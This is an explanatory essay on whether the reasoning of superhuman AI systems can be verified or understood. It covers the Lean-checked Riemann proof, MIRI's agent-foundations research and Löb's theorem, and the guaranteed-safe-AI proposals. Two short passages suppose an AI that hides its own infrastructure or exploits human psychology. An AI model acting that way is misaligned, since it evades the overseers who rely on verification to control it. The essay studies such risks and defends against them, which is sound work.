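# What "understandable" can mean for reasoning by superhuman AI systems

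## Proofs, checkers and the question of understanding

People ordinarily call a piece of reasoning understandable when somebody can follow it and see why the conclusion holds. For most of the history of mathematics, following a proof was also the only way to find out whether it was correct. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of code that software could check. A day later, the maintainers of the checking software announced "full confidence" in the proof, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary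 of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians therefore know that the proof is correct even though its author could not fully explain how it works.

### A small proof, written twice

A much smaller theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, can show what a computer does when it checks a proof. An even number is twice some whole number. So if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*), which is also twice a whole number.

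This is a derivation, a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion. It assumes that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*). A reader could ask for a proof of that, then for a proof of whatever that proof relied on, and so on down to the axioms, the statements mathematicians adopt as starting points. In print, mathematicians stop far short of the axioms and leave out whatever they expect a competent reader to fill in.

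A formal proof states every step, so a program can check each one against fixed rules. Here is the same theorem in Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The top line defines *n* as even if there exists (∃) some *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The theorem below it states that, given a proof `ha` that *a* is even and a proof `hb` that *b* is even, *a* + *b* is even. The symbols `:= by` mark where the statement ends and the proof starts; *MATH300 in Lean 4*, a set of course notes, translates them as "we will prove it by". The two `obtain` lines extract the *m* and *n* of the English version from `ha` and `hb`, along with the facts that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*.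 The rest of the proof shows that there is a number whose double is *a* + *b*. In Lean, a proof of existence is a pair consisting of a witness, here *m* + *n*, and a proof that the witness has the required property (VIASM, 2026). The instruction `rw` (for "rewrite") produces the second part by substituting 2*m* for *a* and 2*n* for *b* and then applying `Nat.mul_add`, the library's name for the rule about brackets.

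Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013. Rocq, long known as Coq, is an older proof assistant. Most of the code in a proof assistant is there for the writer's convenience. For instance, `rw` is a small program that builds a long, very explicit expression that would be tedious to type. In *Introduction to Lean*, students watch such an expression take shape as they enter commands. The finished expression goes to the kernel, the small part of the software that determines whether Lean accepts the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with "the minimum amount of machinery" for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic.

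The kernel's small size limits how much code anyone has to trust. If `rw` has a bug, or if an AI system found its proof by blind trial and error, the worst that should happen is that the kernel rejects the result. But a bug in the kernel itself could let it accept an invalid proof, and kernels have had bugs. Programmers have therefore written several kernels in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

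A proof checker also has to accept some axioms without proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, Lean records which axioms each theorem depends on, and anyone can inspect the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty. Another treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. The third lets a proof treat related objects as the same object, the way 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. It can prove anything, so a finished proof must not contain it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's result depends only on the three standard axioms.

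For anything beyond school arithmetic, authors usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, begun in 2017 and reviewed by its community. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis to the library, well before anyone had a proof.

A few changes to the even-number proof show how much Lean's check covers. Replacing the witness `m + n` with `m * n` makes Lean report an error, because 2*m* + 2*n* is not in general 2*mn*. With the original witness, Lean still accepts the proof if `omega`, which calls an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, replaces the `rw` instruction, though a reader can no longer see which rule about brackets made the proof work. Lean also accepts the proof if the name `IsEven` is changed to `IsPrime` throughout. A careless reader would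 then believe that the sum of two primes is always prime, which is false because 3 + 5 = 8.

A kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions as written, regardless of what they are named. People have to make sure that those definitions match what they meant to ask, a property this report calls statement fidelity. A checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

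### The conclusion, the derivation and the process

"Understanding the proof" of the Riemann hypothesis could mean any of three things, some harder to achieve than others.

The conclusion is the easiest, and takes up one line in Mathlib. The zeta function is defined on the complex numbers (numbers with a "real" and an "imaginary" part), and the line states that every input where the function equals zero, other than the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. That is short enough for a number theorist to inspect quickly. But it rests on a definition of the zeta function, which rests on other definitions. When Sutherland exported Alpöge's five theorems without their proofs, the file still came to 51,692 declarations. The one line is trustworthy because experts had gone over the library material beneath it, for their own purposes, before the proof came along.

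The derivation is everything between the axioms and that line. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of Alpöge's code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it.

The process by which a person or machine came to write the derivation is mostly absent from the finished text. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes the published proof as the end of months or years of work, in which a mathematician tries paths that go nowhere and slowly learns why they fail. Some of that knowledge gets into the writing, because the author knows which steps are central to the argument and which are technical routine. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has written a good deal about AI, calls the knowledge around a proof its "penumbra". The six lines of Lean above have none, since nothing in them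 shows that the witness *m* + *n* was the one idea in the proof and that the rest was bookkeeping.

A person who cannot follow a derivation can still have good reason to rely on its result. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask of any proof announced as checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits some flaw in Lean. Software does most of the checking for the last three. Only the first requires people to understand some mathematics, namely the conclusion of the proof.

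### What "superhuman" adds

An AI system's reasoning can be hard for readers to follow because it is too long, because it uses ideas they do not have, or both. Length is easier to measure. A reader who spent one minute on each line, eight hours a day with no days off, would take about 97 years to read seventeen million lines. One of the checkers in Sutherland's log finished in three minutes and fifteen seconds on 64 processor threads.

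Line counts exaggerate how long a proof would be in ordinary mathematics, though. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that a startup's AI agents turned the Stacks Project, a human-written reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. At the same rate, Alpöge's file would correspond to some 8,000 pages of ordinary mathematics, although this conversion is crude because neither body of code was written to be compact. By November 25 a team at Anthropic, again using Claude, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At a minute a line, reading it would now take a little over five months. Within five days, a proof too long to read in a lifetime had become short enough, so the original length reflected how that version was written and reveals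 little about the theorem.

Some human proofs were hard for any one person to follow in full long before this. In 2019 Buzzard argued that no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* reported. Mathematicians accepted the proof because experts they trusted did. Such a proof has a group of people who have read its parts between them, which a new machine proof may lack.

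Unfamiliar ideas can make even a much shorter proof hard to understand. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a major open question about how addition and multiplication interact. Specialists can read a proof of its length, more than 500 pages, but it relied on so many new definitions and theories that almost none of them could understand it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), two mathematicians eventually translated large parts into more familiar terms and reported a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had failed to understand the work. A complete formal proof would have settled that dispute, because a kernel can check a proof even if its definitions seem unnatural to people, but it would not have made the ideas any easier to understand.

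An AI system might even use concepts that no person could learn, however much time and teaching they had. The Riemann proof is not a clear example, since Alpöge traces its argument to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method for a related problem, so at least part of its origin is familiar. From here on, reasoning counts as "superhuman" if its readers cannot currently follow it unaided. How far teaching, rewriting or better tools can help them follow it is an empirical question.

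### Verifiable and comprehensible

Reasoning is verifiable if some reliable procedure can show it to be correct, whether or not anyone grasps why. It is comprehensible if a person can grasp why the conclusion holds and use the idea elsewhere. The theorem about even numbers is both. If two piles of socks each sort exactly into pairs, the socks will still sort into pairs when the piles are pushed together. Someone who sees this will also see, without being told, that the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three, which they could not learn from the kernel's verdict on the original theorem.

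People can check plenty of everyday reasoning without understanding it. For example, anyone can confirm with a pencil or a calculator that 3,607 times 3,803 is 13,717,421, but hardly anyone could explain why the answer has those digits, except by going through the carrying. Xataka compares Lean's kernel to an auditor who checks that a company's accounts balance without needing to understand its business.

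A false explanation can also make sense to people. Many wrongly believe that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. This explanation is simple and fits the experience of standing near a fire, but the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, during the northern summer. The feeling that something makes sense is a state of the listener, and a fluent speaker can produce it by saying something false.

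Mathematicians are trained to resist that feeling, but a readable argument can fail in mathematics too. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both of the highest honours in mathematics, presented a five-page paper with a seven-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone in the field could read the paper in minutes. In Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged the proof "incorrect, or at best far from complete".

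Which property matters more depends on what people want the reasoning for. Number theorists had proved many results by assuming a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves one generalized form, so results that assumed only that form became unconditional as soon as the proof passed, whether or not anyone understood it. The certificate didn't help mathematicians who hoped to use the proof's ideas on other problems, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* judged the first version too long and too rough for anyone to tell how useful those ideas were. For many mathematicians, finding ideas they can use elsewhere is central to mathematics. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in a 1994 essay, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, that the measure of success is whether the work helps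 people to understand and think more clearly.

### What could settle the question

Whether verification is enough, and what comprehension would add, depends partly on what the words mean and partly on facts, and the two call for different kinds of evidence. Arguments from philosophers and AI safety researchers can expose an ambiguity, or show what someone is committed to by trusting a proof they have not read, but they cannot establish how often that trust is misplaced. Theorems about proofs apply to every possible author, however intelligent, so a limit on how short a proof can be also applies to a superhuman system. But these theorems are about the number of symbols and computing steps, and a proof can be short without anyone being able to understand it.

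Computer proofs since 1976 show what mathematicians did with results they could not read and whether explanations came later. The cases are few and famous, though, and we can't know what would have happened without the computer. A successful attack on a proof checker demonstrates a real flaw, but even many failed attacks are weak evidence that the checker is sound, because the attackers may have missed a flaw. Auditing formal statements against the questions they should capture gives something closer to an error rate, but that rate applies only to the collection examined and depends on how well the auditors read it.

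Experiments come closest to testing understanding directly. A researcher can change how a model writes, or what help a reader gets, and see whether the reader catches more mistakes. But someone has to know the right answer to score the test, so experimenters tend to use problems that people can already solve.

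## Why some AI safety researchers wanted reasoning they could understand

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including systems that reason better than the people who build them. In the 2010s some of these researchers argued that nobody should build such a system without understanding how it thinks. They usually meant that the designers should know why the system's way of reasoning works, rather than that a person should be able to follow each inference. In 2023 and 2024 other researchers proposed doing without this knowledge, as long as the system supplied proofs that a simple program could check.

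### Understanding the method

Much of the early argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California. His understandability principle is that the more people understand what happens inside an AI system, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it, which means making it pursue the goals they intend. Almost everyone who thinks alignment takes deliberate effort would agree, so the principle gives little guidance on what to understand first.

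The effability principle is narrower and more contested. It concerns insight into the "deep structure" of a system's thinking. In *Effability principle*, Yudkowsky gives expected utility as an example of such an insight. An agent that maximizes expected utility assigns a value to each outcome and a probability to each outcome of each action. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot mouse values getting some cheese from a shelf at 10 and missing it at 0. It gives a jump an 80 percent chance of reaching the cheese and a climb 50 percent, so jumping scores 8, climbing scores 5, and the mouse jumps. When the shelf turns out to be too high, the mouse cuts the chance for a jump to 10 percent. Jumping now scores 1, so the mouse climbs, though it still values the cheese at 10.

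An agent can cope with a changing world by improving its beliefs while its goals stay fixed and known. A chess program, for example, could combine a stable preference for winning with better estimates of the best move than any human could make. Its designers would understand its goal and how that goal and its beliefs produced a move. They wouldn't understand why a particular move was good, but the effability principle doesn't require them to.

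Yudkowsky calls the supervisability principle its "chief rival". On this view, designers should put most of their effort into getting a system's outward behaviour right, because they can compare it directly with human behaviour, their one example of aligned behaviour. They have no similar example for the system's internal parts. Supporters of either principle want to understand the system, but they disagree about which facts the design should make clearest.

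MIRI pursued the first approach under the name "highly reliable agent design". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists it separately from "intelligibility", the problem of building agents whose decisions people can understand. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) laid out the research plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They start with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that evolves designs by trial and selection to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The program's solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulated board that left out radio waves would not have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a simple search can succeed for reasons its designers didn't foresee, testing alone can't justify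 confidence in a far more capable one.

They ask instead for a "formal understanding" of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. Their model is the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon answered that a program can list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until the games end, then work backwards from the wins and losses to find the best move now. No computer could finish that list, but the idea explains what a practical chess program approximates when it looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest.

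*MIRI's Approach*, an essay introducing the institute's work, turns this into a test by asking whether you could write a program to solve the problem if you had a computer the size of Jupiter. You could for chess, but when the essay was written, nobody knew how to do it for the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The known brute-force method tries every possible program as a hypothesis about the world and keeps those that predict the agent's observations. But these programs only predict what the sensors will report, and nothing in them marks where the carbon atoms are. To count the diamonds in each possible future, the agent would need a model of the world that it could inspect. A model that the agent can inspect might still be unreadable to people.

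The chess story shows that a theory of a problem can come well before a good solution, but not that it has to. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that practice has often come before theory. Claude is a neural network that nobody designed from a theory of reasoning, yet it worked out much of the Riemann proof. MIRI's claim, though, was that people who build a capable system without knowing why it works have weaker grounds for expecting it to behave well in situations that nobody has tested.

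### Trusting a chess program

Designers who understand a method still have to rely on results they can't foresee. MIRI's researchers call reasoning about such results Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found it impossible to write a story about a mind far beyond the human. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, because otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would look for winning moves and find them.

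*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, uses two chess programs to show how strange this state of knowledge is. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, you write down how likely you think each option is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should conclude that it saw something you missed and lower your estimate of your chance of winning, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should raise that estimate.

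A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second a person would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its play. Each step would be easy to follow, and at the end the person would know the move. But they might still not know why it was good, except that the search had rated it highest. Following every step can therefore give a person less insight than knowing what the steps are for.

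The programmers were confident because they had written the search themselves. With a modern neural network, people mostly have to judge by its record. A record of wins is good evidence about games like those already played, but weaker evidence about what will happen when conditions change. Bird and Layzell's circuit, for example, had a good record only while it was near the computers.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

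The problem is hardest when an AI system builds a smarter successor or rewrites itself. It has to approve the new design without working out everything the successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein studied agents that require formal proofs before taking such a step, partly because people already use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle for these agents.

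Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. T can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any string. Write □P for the statement "T proves P". Löb's theorem then says:

**If T proves "□P → P", then T proves P.**

The statement "□P → P" means that if T proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts T would accept this for every P, but T can prove it only when it can also prove P.

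The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, meaning "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The proof starts from the assumption that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves L, then T proves what L says, namely □L → P. T can also confirm that it has proved L, which gives □L. From these two T gets P. T can carry out this argument about itself, so T proves □L → □P.
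2. By assumption T proves □P → P. Joining this to step 1, T proves □L → P.
3. That is exactly what L says, so T proves L.
4. Having proved L, T also proves □L, and step 2 then gives P.

If P is "0 = 1", then "□P → P" amounts to the claim that T is free of contradictions. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that T can prove this claim only if it can also prove that 0 = 1.

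Suppose an agent acts only when T proves the action safe, and it wants to build a faster successor with the same rule and the same T. The agent knows from the design that the successor will take an action only if T proves that action safe. To approve the successor in advance, the agent would also like to prove in T that any action T proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a given action only if T already proves that action safe. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove that dangerous actions are safe.

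One workaround is to give the parent a stronger system: T plus the assumption that T's proofs are trustworthy. The parent can then approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can approve only descendants that use even weaker systems, and the chain ends after a fixed number of generations. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in simplified models and noted that similar obstacles arise in some systems that reason with probabilities.

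People who rely on Lean are in the same position as the stronger parent. They assume from outside that what Lean proves is true, and no proof inside Lean could establish that. But the obstacle applies only to trusting proofs that nobody has yet seen. If the successor has to hand over a proof for each action, the parent can check that proof in T and reach the same conclusion itself, without any general belief about T. The successor can then act only as fast as the parent can check.

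*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as trusted if people assume that it is safe. Its main theorem is that a safe and trusted system must fail on some tasks that a human can easily and provably solve. For example, a program can be written to ask the system whether the program itself will ever stop. The program runs forever if the system answers "yes", and stops if the system answers "no" or declines to answer. Either answer would be false, so a safe system has to decline. Anyone who assumes that the system is safe can therefore work out that the program stops, but the system cannot say so. The theorem depends on these strict definitions, and people may reasonably settle for a looser kind of trust in practice.

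### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a critique of highly reliable agent design. Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they had no description of its workings that gave them confidence in it. But Dewey doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide such a description. Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10 percent chance after accounting for that other research.

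Dewey's first reason was the lack of precedents. The closest thing to a finished result was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, and Dewey knew of no case where anyone had used such a description to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Another reason was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. The lack of enthusiasm is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dewey also thought MIRI's decision theory work was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

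The third reason was that an alternative existed, based largely on ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano. Developers could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Dewey thought there was about a 75 percent chance that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's. It requires a different sort of understanding, though, because overseers need to judge the system's steps, while MIRI's designers needed to know why a method worked. Judging the steps becomes harder as they grow longer and less familiar. Dewey conceded that learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more powerful than a human.

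Nate Soares of MIRI replied that AIXI had changed little because AI researchers were already using the ideas it combined. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents, because people use their basic theory all the time. Soares also denied that an advanced system would have to be literally proven safe before anyone ran it. He worried about early design choices that look minor but prove hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes.

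This exchange reflected a disagreement about what a theory of good reasoning could be like. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separate several claims that people had been conflating. The most modest is that the research would be of some use. A bolder one, "deconfusion", is that researchers have little hope of aligning advanced AI while they are confused about what agency and reasoning are, even if they never find an exact theory. Two others require a precise theory, which Rice and Manheim define as one that still works when people build two or more further layers on top of it. With such a theory, people might design at least one agent that they understood from the ground up. More ambitiously, they might predict roughly what any agent would do, including one that somebody else had trained as a black box.

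Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support further layers. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are "messy". Abram Demski of MIRI thought that people would someday be able to build agents from the ground up, but doubted that there was any "true rationality out there in the world" to discover. He argued for the work because safety research seemed fairly hopeless while researchers were so confused about what they were studying. One critic, commenting on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, the post by Rice that grew into the paper, welcomed attempts to reduce confusion but wanted them to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

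Arguments like these can show what kind of understanding a plan for safe AI would need, but not that anyone could have it. Neither side could settle whether good reasoning, in minds or machines, is messy, because neither had a theory of such reasoning or a proof that no theory was possible.

### Proofs from systems that nobody understands

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, do not require anyone to understand the reasoner. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, and that a simple program can check its proofs with little computation, such as the roughly 300-line checker for the language Metamath. People could therefore require even an "inscrutable" AI system to prove that an action is safe before letting it act, and the check would work the same way whether the system was friendly or hostile. In their scheme, AI may write the code and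 the proof but not the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into hardware. Graphics processors would run only certified programs, and machines that synthesize DNA would not start without a proof of safety. They also expect the deployed software to be ordinary code. They argue that neural networks are good at learning, but once a network has learned a method, another program can run it. Researchers would use AI tools to extract the method from the network and rewrite it as code with a proof attached. Understanding how the network works internally still matters in this plan, but a machine could do it.

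The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general human-level ability or more. The paper argues that any computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to make the system unsafe, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This is correct for a closed, finite system. If an electronic lock never opens without the right code, a list of all its states and what follows each would prove it. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, too many to list, so a lock can be secure without anyone being able to find the proof. The lack of a known proof is thus much weaker evidence of danger than the argument suggests. A proof about the lock's circuits also doesn't rule out other ways in, such as taking the door off its hinges.

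In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a three-part scheme that makes explicit what a safety guarantee depends on. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible in the model, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

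The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. At level 9, the verifier produces a proof or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and understand. The scale therefore treats verifiability and comprehensibility as separate properties. According to a footnote, level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people "need not understand the system or proof", only the few hundred lines of the verifier.

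People still need to understand something, but it is the world model rather than the AI system. The model should ideally be "interpretable and understandable" because people have to trust that it is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably argue that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI system, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than the skill of a strong player. They add that it may also be harder, and that the only way to find out is to try. People also have to write the specification, and stating formally what they mean is a separate difficulty.

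### The gap between the model and the world

A proof about a model applies to reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If a plan runs for *n* steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan proven safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With a thousand steps and an error chance of one in a thousand per step, even a perfect proof guarantees only about a 37 percent probability of safety.

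Critics have mostly attacked this gap. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, advised readers to be "extremely skeptical" that formal verification would soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argued that to prove a new sequence from the DNA machines is harmless to people, biologists would need to know what it could do in a human body, which he estimated was something like a thousand years of progress away. It is more realistic to promise a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easy early projects. Such a synthesizer would rely on a list of known dangers and could still make dangerous sequences that aren't covered by the list.

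The same difficulty arises with software alone. A commenter on Dickson's article granted that a program can carry a proof that it does what its author wants, but argued that nobody can write a specification that rules out every harm to other systems. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might set off an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Omohundro proposed replacing the surrounding systems with new ones designed to be provably safe, so that no one has to verify arbitrary existing software. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro called that problem "potentially huge" and thought the transition to proven infrastructure would be the period of highest risk.

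That answer does work against a more theoretical objection from some computer scientists, who have argued that no one can show a superintelligent system to be safe because no general method can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a program that prints one sentence and stops is perfectly predictable. The lack of a method that works for every program doesn't prevent people from verifying a program they designed to be verifiable.

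People are harder to model than programs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends using the approach on systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on that post asked how anyone would produce a "sound overapproximation" of human psychology, meaning a description that covers everything a person might actually do. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested including a set of possible human behaviours in the model and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. That is logically sound, but the system can do less as the set gets wider, and if the set includes every possible reaction to every sentence, no conversation can be proved safe.

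They also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to people who prefer testing, since they assume that the future will resemble their tests. Regulators and outsiders would have specific assumptions to dispute, but the reply doesn't show that those assumptions will be good enough to justify the word "guarantee".

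### The programmes in 2025 and 2026

MIRI had largely given up its own programme by then. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), it had moved away from agent foundations because it was "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Their change of course is consistent with the idea that designers ought to understand how a system reasons, because someone who holds that idea and expects the systems to be built before they are understood has a reason to ask for a halt.

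Automated proof has advanced much as its supporters hoped. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a program that proved 82.6 percent of a collection of Metamath theorems that people had already proved. Three years later, the Riemann proof reached level 9 on the verifier scale. But proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't require a world model, and this theorem's specification was already in Mathlib.

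Work on world models has moved more slowly. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, worked with others on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed a "Scientist AI". This system would generate causal theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. It would give probabilities instead of certificates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes agents that would learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyze. It cites existing methods for measuring a simplified model's error, but presents the combined system as a goal for future research. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026) reviewed 163 works on the safety of world models and concluded that accurate predictions are not enough to show that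 a model is safe to act on. An error in what the system observes, remembers or does can still lead to a harmful decision, and can persist when the model next updates.

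## Philosophical arguments about proofs too long to survey

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs decades before AI systems began to write them. Their main example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check more than a thousand cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. Some philosophers denied that this was a proof. Others accepted it but thought that mathematics had become partly an experimental science. Another group was more concerned with what people want from a proof besides knowledge that the theorem is true.

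### Wittgenstein on copying a proof

In notes from the late 1930s, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that a mathematical proof must be *übersichtlich*, which translators render as "perspicuous" or "surveyable". *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) quotes the passage, in which Wittgenstein counts something as a proof only if people can easily reproduce it and be certain whether two copies are the same proof. Copies may differ in handwriting or ink, as long as they keep what is essential.

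Suppose someone tries to prove that 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 by drawing two rows of a thousand strokes and counting them. One attempt gives 1,998 and the next gives 2,001. People would say that somebody had miscounted or left out a stroke, not that the sum varies, and they would rely on the ordinary sum in digits to say so. The drawing is useless as a proof because people can't tell whether they have drawn the same thing twice.

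Wittgenstein separated proofs from experiments on the grounds that repeating an experiment can give a different result without anyone having made a mistake, whereas if repeating a calculation gives a different result, at least one of the calculations was wrong.

Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, stresses that Wittgenstein didn't require a proof to be short, easy or graspable at once. On this reading, the 17-million-line Riemann proof might count as surveyable, since computers can copy the file exactly and confirm that two copies match. That depends on whether people must be able to copy and compare it themselves. Later writers often use "surveyable" in a stronger sense, to mean that a proof is short and ordered enough for one person to take in as a whole, which the Riemann proof clearly is not.

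### Tymoczko's dilemma

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. A traditional proof convinces people, and they can both survey it and formalize it.
2. The four-colour proof convinces people and they can formalize it, but nobody can survey the computer's part.
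3. People accept that part because they trust the computer, and their reasons for trusting it are empirical, such as evidence that the machine works properly.
4. Knowledge of the theorem therefore rests partly on something like an experiment.

Philosophers had usually held that mathematical knowledge is *a priori*, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on observation. If Tymoczko's premises are right, people must either keep the old idea of proof and say that nobody has proved the four-colour theorem, or accept the theorem and admit that some mathematical knowledge is *a posteriori*, justified partly by observation. Tymoczko accepted the theorem, while Stuart Shanker kept the old idea of proof and concluded in 1987 that Appel and Haken had found an empirical solution to the four-colour problem but hadn't proved a theorem.

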